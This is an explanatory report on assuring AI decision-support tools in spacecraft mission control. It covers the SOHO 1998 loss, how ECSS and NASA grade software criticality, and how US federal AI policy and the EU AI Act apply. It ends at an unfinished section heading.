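# Safety and Assurance of AI Decision Support in Spacecraft Mission Operations

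## What does AI decision support do in mission control, and how can it do harm?

Spacecraft mission operations is the work of monitoring a satellite or probe's health after launch, planning its activities and sending it instructions. Most of this work happens on the ground, in a control centre. AI decision support is software in that control centre, usually built with machine learning (methods that fit a program to past data instead of having a programmer write out the rules). It helps people notice problems, work out the cause and choose a response. The software has no authority over the spacecraft, so people make the decisions and send the commands.

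That arrangement removes some dangers and leaves others. Which ones it leaves depends on how controllers actually work.

### From a contact pass to a command

According to the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2008), which writes the standards for European space projects, a control team includes spacecraft controllers, operations engineers, mission planners, flight dynamics engineers (who handle orbits and manoeuvres) and ground systems operators. The team can reach the spacecraft only while a ground station has it in view. For a satellite in low orbit, this window, called a contact or pass, lasts minutes, and controllers must send all their commands within it. Between passes, the spacecraft records data and operates on its own.

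During the pass, the spacecraft sends down telemetry, which is measurements of its own state such as temperatures, voltages and operating modes. Each of the GRACE Follow-On satellites, which map Earth's gravity field, has about 80,000 housekeeping parameters (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*). Nobody reads all of these on every pass, so a computer reads them first.

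Mission control monitors telemetry mostly with limit checks, fixed rules that raise an alarm when a value leaves a set range. A parameter often has a "soft" limit and a wider "hard" one (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025, *Innovating Space Operations with AI*). Some missions add conditional limits, which apply only while another parameter has a given value, because a unit that runs warm in one mode should run cool in another. Limit checks are easy to understand and test, but they miss values that are within range and still wrong for the moment. Engineers usually find these subtler problems by hand, which *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) calls expensive and error-prone.

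When an alarm sounds, the crew's first job is to make sure the satellite is safe, before trying to explain the alarm. *Mission Assurance Practices for Satellite Operations* (Childers, 2013), a guide written with US government and industry, lists six things to confirm: believable telemetry is arriving, commands are getting through, and the spacecraft's attitude (the direction it points), power, temperatures and payload are under control. The crew also has to rule out a fault in the ground equipment. If the satellite is not safe, the crew turns to a flight control procedure, a written and pre-tested sequence of steps and commands. Contingency procedures cover faults that engineers foresaw. The crew may run some of these without asking anyone, as soon as the stated entry conditions hold.

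Often the spacecraft has already put itself into safe mode, which gives operators time to think. ECSS (2023) defines safe mode as a configuration in which the spacecraft can remain safely for a specified period without help from the ground. The spacecraft typically switches off everything inessential and may turn to a set angle to the Sun.

When a problem has no ready procedure, an anomaly response team of technical specialists works on it, if possible with people from the factory. They collect the recorded telemetry, build a timeline, rule out candidate causes and write a recovery plan, which they test on the best simulator they have. A separate review board must approve any change to a satellite that is already safe and stable. Operators prepare the telecommands, the instructions sent to the spacecraft, only after these steps. For complex or critical sequences, Childers recommends that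 two people confirm the command before uplink. Commands that could do serious damage generally need two steps, one to enable and one to execute. Afterwards, the telemetry shows whether the spacecraft did what the team intended.

### Four kinds of help

AI can enter this chain at four points, each closer to the telecommand than the one before.

The most distant function is flagging novelties, which are data unlike past data. The software learns what a parameter normally looks like and marks stretches that differ, as the ATHMoS tool does daily at the German Space Operations Center. An anomaly is a novelty that matters to the health or work of the spacecraft. ECSS dropped "anomaly" from its 2023 glossary, but Childers similarly defines it as an event that threatens the system's safety or degrades its performance.

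Novel telemetry often does not indicate an anomaly. Kotowski and colleagues give the example of a reset, which is a "rare nominal event" if controllers commanded it and an anomaly if the unit reset by itself. The telemetry may look much the same in both cases, but the command log differs. In the data of one European Space Agency (ESA) mission, engineers and machine-learning specialists marked 613 rare nominal events and 31 anomalies. A detector that flagged all of these events would identify novelty correctly, but about 95 in every 100 alerts would be of no use to controllers. Helmsauer and colleagues call such detections "mathematically novel but operationally irrelevant". One remedy is to give the software access to the commands. In a monitoring suite that Policella and colleagues describe, engineers can define a signature such as "this on-board event, with no telecommand around that time",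 which picks out a reconfiguration that nobody ordered.

The same suite can also help engineers diagnose causes. It can compare the telemetry just before a marked event with telemetry from unrelated periods, train a classifier to tell them apart, and rank the parameters that best distinguish the two. This gives engineers a short list of parameters to check, but the list shows only correlations and may not include the cause. A related tool, made for the engineers who run ground stations, sorts new incidents into root-cause categories. One of its two methods picks the most common category among the most similar past incidents. That is sensible for recurring faults, but it cannot identify a cause that nobody has recorded before.

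Retrieving or proposing procedures brings AI even closer to choosing commands, because flight control procedures contain commands, and picking a procedure largely determines which ones are used. The ground-station tool includes an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on text to produce text. The assistant searches incident logs, anomaly reports, emails and chats and writes an answer from them. Another model then checks whether the retrieved documents support the answer. An assistant of the same design could point flight controllers to a procedure.

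Drafting commands is the closest of all, and operators have already tried it, with the Perseverance rover's drives on Mars in December 2025.

A command-adjacent recommendation is AI output that proposes or drafts an action on the spacecraft, which a person must approve before anything is uplinked. Draft commands and proposed procedures clearly fit this definition, while a novelty flag alone does not. Diagnoses are harder to classify. "This sensor has failed" proposes no action, but controllers normally respond to a failed sensor by commanding the spacecraft to stop using it.

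### Why advice can be hazardous

Human approval is a real barrier to harm because bad advice has no effect by itself and a controller can reject it. Space standards take such operational barriers into account when setting software's criticality category, which determines how strictly developers must build and check it.

When operators approve an uplink, they confirm that the commands match the approved procedure and go out in the right order. This catches slips but not a correct command sent for a mistaken reason, since that command matches its procedure exactly. The response team and the review board should examine the reasons earlier, but a tired crew in a hurry can skip that stage.

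Typing errors can also get past expert review. Childers recounts how one commercial team, while raising a satellite's orbit, built an unplanned thruster command by hand. The attitude control specialist checked the command but missed a letter O typed in place of a zero. The satellite fired two thrusters for much longer than planned and tumbled so violently that the connection to a solar wing's drive most likely broke. Running the command through the command compiler would have caught the error.

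A person or program giving advice can fail in four basic ways: missing an anomaly, raising a false alarm, blaming the wrong part for a fault, or recommending an action that the spacecraft does not need or cannot survive at that moment. All four happened during the operation of one spacecraft in 1998, with no AI involved.

### SOHO, June 1998

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) is a joint mission of ESA and NASA, launched in December 1995 to watch the Sun from a point between the Sun and Earth. Controllers lost contact with it early on 25 June 1998, US Eastern time. The joint investigation, NASA/ESA (1998), found that the errors were all made on the ground, with no anomaly on board before the loss.

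SOHO carried three gyroscopes to measure its roll, meaning rotation about the axis that points at the Sun. Gyro A served the emergency safe mode, Gyro B served a fault detector for excessive roll, and Gyro C served the main attitude computer. Gyros wear out, so the operations team had edited a command procedure to let them spin Gyro A down when they did not need it. The edit left out the command that lets the on-board software spin Gyro A up again if safe mode starts. On 24 June the team used that option for the first time, and from then on safe mode would have started without a working gyro.

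At 7:16 that evening, a false alarm put SOHO into safe mode. Another faulty command sequence had left Gyro B in its high-gain setting, so it showed a roll rate 20 times the true one and triggered the fault detector. The recovery that followed relied on the gyro that was not spinning.

The team found and corrected the gain error but did not notice that Gyro A was not spinning. About two hours after the alarm they began the recovery, and SOHO moved to a mode in which its computer steered by Gyro A. The gyro read zero because it was at rest. The computer, as designed, subtracted a small correction for the drift of a spinning gyro, about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second, and so calculated a slow roll that did not exist. Over a quarter of an hour, that error adds up to roughly 0.15 degrees. The thrusters fired to cancel the false roll and gave SOHO a real one. Gyro A could not sense it but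 Gyro B could, and at 10:35 the fault detector tripped again, this time correctly.

Controllers now had conflicting readings from two gyros, a steady zero from A and a changing rate from B. They quickly and wrongly decided that B was faulty. At 11:53 they commanded Gyro B off and left the roll detector disabled. Standard procedure called for a formal review board before anyone declared a key component failed, but nobody convened one. The thrusters spun SOHO up again with no roll detection. A third safe mode at 12:38 could not steady the spacecraft, and telemetry stopped five minutes later.

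The team also began the second recovery only 46 minutes after the second alarm, although SOHO's designers had built its safe mode to hold for at least 48 hours. (The 48 hours assumed a working Gyro A, so the true margin was smaller.) In their haste, they skipped two checks in the operations script: confirming that Gyro A was spinning and looking at the last three telemetry frames stored before the alarm. According to NASA/ESA, checking Gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the loss.

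Three of the four regulators that let SOHO draw on its batteries had been off the power bus for months without anyone noticing. The investigators found no sign that this helped cause the loss of control, but it may have cut short the telemetry in the final minutes, when the engineers most needed it.

SOHO drifted for weeks before brief radio signals reached Earth again in early August, as Hellemans reported in *The Independent*. By December all its instruments were collecting data, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998), but the spacecraft had lost its roll gyro redundancy, which made any later recovery riskier.

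A diagnostic tool could have made this worse. Given one gyro with steady output and one with varying output, it could well have ranked the second as the likely fault, which would have seemed to confirm what two engineers already thought. But the case also supports automation. The old control centre had no convenient display for the stored frames, a deficiency reported in 1994. The investigators thought the state of Gyro A would have been obvious with those frames on the screen, and they recommended extending automatic monitoring to all telemetry if possible. A tool that showed the crew the frames could have saved the mission months of trouble, even without diagnosing which gyro had failed.

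### Verification, validation and assurance

Checking a product, such as SOHO's edited procedure, involves both verification and validation. Verification, as ECSS defines it, demonstrates with objective evidence that the product follows its specifications and is free of defects. Validation, which has to come after verification, demonstrates that the product can do its intended job in its intended operational environment.

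The SOHO team had an informal specification in an email from an engineer at the spacecraft's manufacturer, who said that whoever spins down Gyro A must re-enable the software that restarts it. Checking the procedure line by line against that rule would have shown that the procedure broke it. NASA/ESA found that the team had run its changes on a simulator, without a code walk-through or independent review, and that the simulator lacked some of the software changes made on the spacecraft. Validating the procedure would have meant testing it as part of the whole day's plan, including a day on which safe mode starts.

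Verification and validation can give very different results for an AI tool. Developers might verify a novelty detector by showing that it flags a required share of the marked events in archived telemetry. Validating it means showing that controllers on a real shift, with manoeuvres going on and a pass about to end, get warnings they can use. A detector that flags every manoeuvre can pass the first test but fail the second.

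Assurance is the wider term, which ECSS describes as planned and systematic activities that give "adequate confidence that an entity fulfils its requirements". The requirement for a limit check can be written in one line, such as raising an alarm above a given voltage. The requirement for an anomaly detector is much harder to write down, because whether an event counts as an anomaly depends on what the engineers had planned and what the spacecraft needs that day, and a list of past anomalies may not include the next one.

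## How do space standards set the level of assurance?

ECSS and NASA both set the level of assurance largely by what a failure could cause, though by different methods. Neither assigns advisory software a fixed level, so the level depends on how much the mission relies on the advice. A detector that sorts plots for a monthly report needs less scrutiny than one that a crew trusts to save the spacecraft.

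### Severity and category in the ECSS system

ECSS projects grade the function before they grade the software. A function is a job that the system has to do, such as keeping a battery healthy, and software may do all of it or only a part. Engineers work out the worst thing that could follow if the function failed and place it on one of four severity levels. They then ask whether anything else would limit the harm. The two answers together give the software's criticality category, from A (strictest) to D. In plain words, the rules in ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) come to this:

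| Worst effect if the function fails | Nothing else protects the function | A compensating provision protects it | The software is itself part of the compensating provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic (level 1):** death or permanently disabling injury, loss of a crewed vehicle that the system connects with, severe environmental harm, loss of launch site facilities, loss of the system, or a failure that spreads | A | B | A |
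| **Critical (level 2):** loss of the mission, temporarily disabling injury, or major damage to the environment, property, ground facilities or connected spacecraft | B | C | B |
| **Major (level 3):** major degradation of the mission | C | D | C |
| **Minor or negligible (level 4):** minor degradation of the mission, or any lesser effect | D | no entry | no entry |

The safety standard classes "loss of the system" as catastrophic, while the dependability standard classes "loss of the mission" as only critical. For a single uncrewed satellite these could be the same event, so a project has to decide which classification applies before it grades anything. Loss of the mission seems the natural reading for a science satellite whose failure endangers nobody.

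A compensating provision is hardware, software or an operational procedure that limits the harm if the function fails. It must meet conditions in the ECSS dependability and safety standards, so human monitoring does not qualify automatically. The rule requires "at least one" provision, but the category drops by one step at most, however many provisions there are.

A program that protects another must take the category that the protected program would otherwise have had. To lower a complicated program from category B to C, for example, developers must build the program that guards it to category B. This is worthwhile if the guard is a simple limit check and the program it guards is a neural network, because the stricter requirements then apply to the simpler program. ECSS also recommends against using one machine-learning model to compensate for another, because both could fail from the same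 cause. Two detectors trained on the same archive, for example, might both miss a fault that the archive does not contain.

Operational procedures have no software category of their own, so relying on them looks like the easiest way to lower the category of a piece of software. Whether a human check justifies the lower category depends on how people behave, which the category table does not cover.

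Under the rule, the category also does not depend on how often the software fails. A detector that catches 99 faults in 100 gets the same category as one that catches 90, if a miss would have the same consequence. Better performance may help a project show that it meets a category's requirements, but it does not move the tool into a lower category.

The category then determines which requirements apply. ECSS's *Software* (2025), the current edition of the main software engineering standard, covers the ground segment as well as spacecraft and launchers, and an annex adjusts the requirements to each category. The 2025 edition also treats code from generative AI as manually written, so a team that has a language model write its limit checks must verify them as if a programmer had written them. This rule applies to ordinary software written by AI and does not help with a monitor whose behaviour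 comes from training.

### One monitor, three categories

Suppose a satellite's battery can develop a slow fault that ends the mission unless controllers act within two days. A machine-learning monitor reads the power telemetry and flags early signs of the fault, but it sends no commands. Loss of the mission is classed as critical, so the monitor is part of a level 2 function.

The monitor is category B if nothing else would reveal the fault in time. It drops to category C if a written procedure that meets the ECSS conditions has an engineer inspect the battery's voltages and temperatures every day, with enough time left to respond. A conventional limit check could also lower the monitor to category C, but because the check is software, it would have to be category B itself.

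The instruction "Inspect the battery telemetry daily" protects the mission when the monitor misses a fault. An engineer told only to "Review everything the monitor flags" can catch false alarms but will never see a missed fault, which could cause the loss of the satellite.

Monitoring can also lower the category of the software being monitored. For example, a failure in the software that controls an uncrewed cargo vehicle's approach to a crewed space station could destroy the station. That effect is catastrophic, so the software starts in category A. To lower it to category B, the project writes an operational procedure in which ground controllers watch the thruster telemetry and order the vehicle to retreat if something looks wrong.

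A procedure that serves as the compensating provision for a catastrophic function may need no AI if controllers can see the problem on their own displays. If they wait for a machine-learning monitor to flag it, the monitor becomes part of the compensating provision and is therefore category A, even though it only advises. The ECSS machine learning handbook covers only categories B, C and D, so it doesn't help the project here. The ordinary standards help little either, since ECSS itself holds that their quality requirements do not suit learning systems.

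The same trained model, with the same accuracy, can therefore need category C, B or A assurance. The category applies to a particular use of the model and depends on whether the operators rely on it or merely have it available. A supplier can build a monitor to category C standards but cannot promise that category C will be enough for every customer.

Reliance can also change without any change to the software. If the satellite's operator cancels the daily battery inspection to save money, the monitor moves from category C to B that day, because the inspection had kept it in the lower category. This is likely, since cheaper operations are one of the benefits ECSS expects from AI, and the staff savings that justify buying the monitor may come from cancelling the inspection.

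The rule does not depend on how autonomous the AI is. The handbook borrows a three-level scale from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, ranging from AI that assists a person to AI that acts much more independently, but the criticality table does not use it. The monitor for the cargo vehicle is at the assisting end of the scale and is still in category A. ECSS does recommend that designers consider what would happen if the AI were wrong, and that every project carry out at least an FMEA, a table of possible failures and their effects.

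### NASA's classes

NASA instead starts from what the software is for. The directive *NASA Software Engineering Requirements* (NPR 7150.2D; NASA, 2022) sorts software into six classes. Class A is software for human spaceflight, and Class B covers uncrewed space systems. Class C is mission support, Class D is mostly engineering tools and research, Class E is for exploring design concepts, and Class F is business computing. The definitions also reflect how critical the system is to NASA's major programmes, how far people depend on it, how complex it is and how much the agency has invested. If two classes seem to fit, the project must use the higher one.

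NASA's companion standard, *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), NASA-STD-8739.8B, lists what assurance staff should check against each of the directive's requirements. NASA (2026) describes its online handbook as the agency's authoritative source for both documents and the guidance on them. The directive and standard apply to NASA's own centres, and to contractors, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, only as far as a contract or agreement specifies. The current directive expires on 8 March 2027, so a project now in planning may have to follow a new revision.

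Some practitioners still cite NASA-STD-8719.13, which NASA cancelled in June 2020 after merging its content into revision A of NASA-STD-8739.8. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics*, a September 2025 presentation by Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues from the robotics company MDA Space and the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, lists it among the standards for certifying safety-related software. A guidebook with almost the same number, NASA-GB-8719.13, is still on the current standard's reference list, which may add to the confusion. A new safety plan should cite NASA-STD-8739.8B.

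NASA's Class D includes ground software that "provides decision support for non-mission critical situations", but excludes any software that can affect a mission's primary or secondary objectives. An AI monitor that watches for a mission-ending battery fault can therefore hardly qualify, even if it only advises operators.

Class C fits a separate monitoring tool better. NASA's examples of Class C software include ground support software for real-time analysis, including monitoring, and software that analyses trends in engineering parameters. Class B covers software that a mission needs to operate the spacecraft or achieve its primary objectives, such as fault protection and the stations where flight controllers work. The same detector could therefore be Class C if it runs as a separate analysis program and Class B if it is part of the controllers' station.

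A prototype can begin in Class E, as long as it does not support operations and nobody uses it for decisions about an operational system. Once a programme adopts the prototype for operational use, the project should move it to the class that fits that use. If any system comes to meet the definition of a higher or lower class, the project manager must update the plans and any supplier contracts.

The software's class determines which requirements apply. Peer review of requirements, code and test procedures is compulsory for Classes A to C and optional for Class D. Developers of Class A software need at least a level 3 rating on CMMI, an industry scale for the maturity of software organisations, and developers of Class B software generally need level 2. The directive sets no such rating for Class C. A project may ask for relief from a requirement, but it must record the risk and its reasons,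 and a designated technical authority must approve the request.

### Safety-critical software and independent checking

The class is only part of NASA's answer. Each project must also decide whether each software component is safety-critical. NASA uses the term broadly, for anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure, so an uncrewed satellite can have safety-critical software. Under NASA-STD-8739.8B, a component qualifies if the hazard analysis shows that it does at least one of the following:

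- causes or contributes to a hazardous condition
- controls or mitigates a hazardous condition
- controls safety-critical functions
- mitigates damage when a hazardous condition occurs
- detects, reports and takes corrective action in a potentially hazardous state.

The battery monitor detects and reports faults but takes no corrective action, so on a literal reading it does not meet the last criterion. It still becomes safety-critical if the hazard analysis relies on it to prevent a battery fault from causing the loss of the mission, because it is then mitigating a hazard. A monitor that controllers could do without is less likely to be classified as safety-critical. As under ECSS, the classification depends on how much the mission relies on the monitor.

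Software with this label must have a simple code structure and tests that achieve full coverage of the code by a demanding measure, described below. For safety-critical and mission-critical systems, NASA also requires software to check prerequisites before it executes a safety-critical command. In the SOHO recovery, people were responsible for checking prerequisites, and they skipped the check that Gyro A was spinning.

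Large projects also need independent verification and validation (IV&V), which is checking by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. NASA requires IV&V for Category 1 projects, which are its most expensive or highest-priority ones, and for Category 2 projects whose payloads fall into the two strictest risk classes. Senior managers can also select other projects for it. The head of safety and mission assurance makes the final decision on any request to relax the requirement.

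For an AI monitor, the IV&V team's most relevant duty is to independently test every software requirement that traces to a hazard, its cause or its mitigation. The team must also confirm that the project's tests have objective pass criteria for both normal and abnormal conditions. It must track software changes and look for new risks, because a small correction can affect other parts of the system. Retraining a model should count as a software change, since it can alter the output for any input.

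These triggers depend on the project, not the tool. A small mission could depend entirely on an AI monitor and still not qualify for an IV&V team. That seems backwards for this kind of software, since small missions also have the fewest engineers to notice what the monitor misses.

### What NASA says about AI

NASA applies these rules to AI as well. The summary of its handbook topic on AI and software engineering describes AI as "implemented in software and governed by software development processes". A related topic, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, confirms that every applicable requirement of NPR 7150.2 still holds, and it counts the training data and the model's learned weights as part of the product. Projects have to archive, document and control versions of both, as they would source code.

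In the same topic, NASA recommends that, until agency policy develops further, projects use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NASA's recommendation is guidance and does not have the force of the directive's requirements.

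NASA also warns that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles. It still allows projects to use AI as safety-critical code if they vet their plan for development, training and testing, and can explain why they want AI there and whether it will act without other checks. The two statements are compatible if approval rests on the signing authority's judgement of the evidence rather than proof, which leaves that authority a lot of discretion.

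### The two routes side by side

The routes agree on the battery monitor and the cargo vehicle monitor. The entries in the NASA column follow the published definitions, but a technical authority could decide a borderline case differently.

| How the mission uses the monitor | ECSS | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Battery monitor as a prototype on archived data, with no influence on operations | No category until it becomes part of the project's product | Class E |
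| Battery monitor in service, with an independent daily inspection that would catch the fault in time | Category C | Class C as a separate tool, Class B inside the controllers' station; perhaps not safety-critical |
| Battery monitor in service as the only means of catching the fault | Category B | Class B; safety-critical |
| Cargo vehicle monitor that triggers the procedure protecting a crewed station | Category A, outside the machine learning handbook | Class A; safety-critical |

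The ECSS and NASA letters match in places but measure different things. ECSS grades a consequence, then explicitly allows a lower grade where there is protection. NASA's class definitions don't allow this reduction. NASA instead addresses protection later, in the hazard analysis, where it tells projects to consider independent hardware, software, barriers and administrative measures. An independent inspection might therefore keep the battery monitor from being safety-critical without changing its NASA class.

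NASA and ECSS also treat low-cost missions differently. NASA puts CubeSat mission software in Class C, along with all software for its most risk-tolerant payloads. The battery monitor for a CubeSat would therefore be Class C even if the whole mission depended on it. In the ECSS table, loss of the mission is critical whatever the mission cost, although a project can tailor the resulting requirements.

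### Standards written for deterministic software

Gasperski and colleagues object that the established ECSS and NASA software standards take no account of AI or machine learning. They cite a cancelled NASA number, but this does not weaken their objection. The standards bodies largely agree. ECSS accepts that projects cannot verify and validate machine learning for critical applications with its standard requirements, which it wrote with deterministic control algorithms in mind. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) likewise contrasts AI's "dynamic and probabilistic nature" with conventional deterministic software.

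"Deterministic" is a slightly misleading way to distinguish conventional software from machine learning, because many trained models, once frozen, give the same output for the same input. Much of the randomness comes from training, though ECSS notes that some can remain in operation. The greater difficulty is that nobody wrote down the model's behaviour. An assurance engineer can trace a requirement in conventional software through the design and lines of code to a test, but a neural network's code is generic, and its behaviour depends on numbers set during training.

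NASA's coverage rule requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means that tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For example, a conventional rule might raise an alarm if the battery is hot and its heater is off. Three tests are enough to show that the program uses both conditions as intended: the alarm should sound when the battery is hot and the heater is off, but not when the battery is hot and the heater is on, or when the battery is cool and the heater is off.

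A neural network can run as a short loop of multiplications and additions with very few decisions of this kind, so a handful of inputs may exercise all of its code. NASA also limits cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, to 15 for each safety-critical component unless someone approves an exception. The loop could stay below that limit even if the network had a million learned weights. The monitor could therefore pass the coverage and complexity checks and still miss the battery fault.

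NASA recognises this and tells projects that traditional code coverage does not apply to such models. It asks them to show that each component of the network affects the output, and to validate the model on data beyond the training and test sets. Validation on new data is more informative about the battery, because showing that every component has an effect rules out idle parts but not wrong effects.

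The objection does not apply to an expert system made of written if-then rules, which is ordinary code that engineers can inspect, review and test under the existing standards. ECSS asks for AI-specific verification and validation when a system learns from data, or when its rules interact in ways that a decision tree cannot easily describe.

It does not undermine the grading either, because severity depends on what the function does for the mission, and engineers can assess that while treating the model as a black box. ECSS points out that they can even draw up the FMEA without knowing how the model will work inside. The difficulty comes afterwards, when engineers know that their monitor needs category B assurance and have to decide what evidence would provide it.

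For that stage, ECSS advises projects to apply the ordinary software standards as far as they reasonably can and to skip activities that depend on features a learned model lacks. It also proposes surrounding the model with a safety cage of simple checks and fallbacks to contain the remaining risk. When ECSS published the handbook in November 2024, neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished a standard for qualifying AI, and each project had to define its own. Two missions could therefore put the same monitor in the same category and still accept very different evidence for it.

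## What do laws and government AI policies require?

Engineering standards such as those of ECSS bind a project only when a customer writes them into a contract or an agency adopts them for its own work. A law, by contrast, applies even to an operator that never agreed to it, and a regulator can enforce it by imposing a fine or withdrawing a licence. Few laws deal with AI in a control centre. The space treaties are decades older than these tools, and the European Union wrote its AI law mainly for other uses. The most detailed AI rules that could cover a telemetry monitor are US government policy, which binds federal agencies but not private operators.

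### US agencies and high-impact AI

The main policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. NASA must follow it, but it creates no rights or obligations for the public.

The memorandum also covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf. That probably includes AI at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which a university runs for NASA and which operates the Perseverance rover. The legal definition of "agency" excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, so the laboratory's duties would come from NASA through its contract.

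The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect certain interests, including human health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as high-value property. A tool can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision.

A science satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars is presumably high-value property. On a plain reading, a monitor that is the only way to catch a mission-ending battery fault is therefore high-impact, even though it only gives advice. If engineers also inspect the battery every day, the monitor's output may no longer be a principal basis for what they do. The classification depends on how much the engineers rely on the monitor, as it does under the ECSS and NASA standards.

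OMB also lists uses of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. One is the movement of vehicles or craft, "whether land, sea, air, or underground", that could seriously injure people. The list does not mention spacecraft, so NASA does not have to rebut a presumption that a tool for drafting an uncrewed probe's commands is high-impact. The list is not exhaustive, however, so NASA must still check whether the tool meets the general definition of high-impact AI.

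Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. If the agency cannot see a supplier's code, model or data, it must test the tool in other ways, such as sending it queries and observing the answers. The agency must also train operators to interpret the output, keep monitoring performance, and provide human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate and no minimum length of trial.

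The assessment must include plans to reassess the tool after a significant modification. A change in how people use the tool counts as a significant modification even if the software stays the same, so cancelling the daily battery inspection could trigger a reassessment.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. There are ways out:

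- Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.
- The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.
- The memorandum does not cover national security systems, or software that follows only human-written rules, such as ordinary limit checks.
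- It does not cover research either, unless the aim is to develop AI for an agency's own use.

### How NASA classifies its tools

NASA's public documents do not make clear whether a telemetry monitor is high-impact. NASA (2024) wrote its compliance plan for an earlier OMB memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced. Under the plan, the leaders and technical experts of the group using a tool first judge whether it affects safety, and the Chief AI Officer's team checks their judgement. The plan relies heavily on NASA's existing engineering and safety processes and treats an order to stop using a tool as a "last resort".

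Federal agencies had to produce new AI plans by 30 September 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found no plan from NASA, which cited the government shutdown. Under its charter, NASA's AI Strategy Board is responsible for reviewing safety assessments and waivers and integrating them into the agency's risk management.

Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some uses of commercial software together, but they must report each high-impact use individually. In May 2026 FedScoop counted over 400 uses in NASA's inventory, the overwhelming majority in a pilot or not yet deployed. On its *AI Inventory* web page, NASA likewise describes many activities in its 2026 submission as still in formulation or development. NASA's summary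 of the 2024 inventory groups tools by purpose, with Perseverance's navigation under autonomous exploration. The high-impact definition depends on how far controllers rely on a tool, which neither its purpose nor its stage of development shows.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 contains no replacement, and *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that a directive released in October has new language in line with M-25-21. However, Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new term the legal definition of AI, so a NASA document about "SI" may well concern the same telemetry monitors as one about "AI".

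*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) also requires federal contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and it requires agencies to give users a way to report violations. These rules would apply if NASA bought an assistant for flight controllers, but they would not require a test of whether the assistant finds the right procedure. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

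### US licences for commercial operators

M-25-21 does not bind a company that operates its own satellites for its own customers. If the company operates a spacecraft for NASA, the contract can impose both the AI policy and NASA's software standards. No federal statute sets safety requirements for AI in satellite control, and new requirements look unlikely under the present administration. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

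Three agencies license parts of a commercial mission. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio transmissions, and the Commerce Department licenses private imaging of Earth. None of them has general authority over what a satellite does in orbit, although the FCC uses its radio licences to impose rules on space debris.

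The FCC's satellite rules (Part 25) make the licensee responsible for operating its station properly. An applicant must also certify that it will assess the risk whenever it receives a collision warning, and reduce it if necessary. The rules do not address AI. An operator need not disclose that software recommends its manoeuvres, and using such software does not reduce its responsibility. In October 2025 the FCC proposed replacing Part 25 with a new Part 100.

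### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding on companies that supply AI in the EU or use it there professionally. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of products covered by listed EU laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices, or systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act. None of the listed product laws is specifically about spacecraft.

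Annex III of the AI Act does not list satellite control. The nearest entry covers safety components in managing "critical digital infrastructure", road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble explains critical digital infrastructure by referring to one heading in a separate directive on critical entities. Operators of ground infrastructure are covered under that directive's space heading, which the AI Act does not refer to.

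The digital heading includes providers of public communications networks, some of which use satellites. A tool that protects a broadband constellation from collisions could therefore be high-risk, while the same tool protecting Earth-observation satellites would not be. This seems arbitrary, since the debris from a collision would be equally dangerous in either case. The broadband operator could still argue that its tool falls under the Act's exception for systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment.

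If the tool were classified as high-risk, its supplier would have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The oversight provisions mention people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The company using the tool would have to assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

These duties were originally due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to new dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, even the broadband operator has no high-risk duties yet.

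The duties that already apply are lighter. Since February 2025, companies have had to take steps to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, although the Commission's proposal would soften this. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models, including the language models behind many assistants, have had to document them. These documentation duties do not apply to a control centre that only uses such a model.

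The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who operates it. The Act therefore does not cover a contractor's monitor for a purely military satellite. If the contractor also uses the monitor for a civilian satellite, the Act covers that use. M-25-21 instead excludes national security systems as defined in US law.

### Cybersecurity and the proposed EU Space Act

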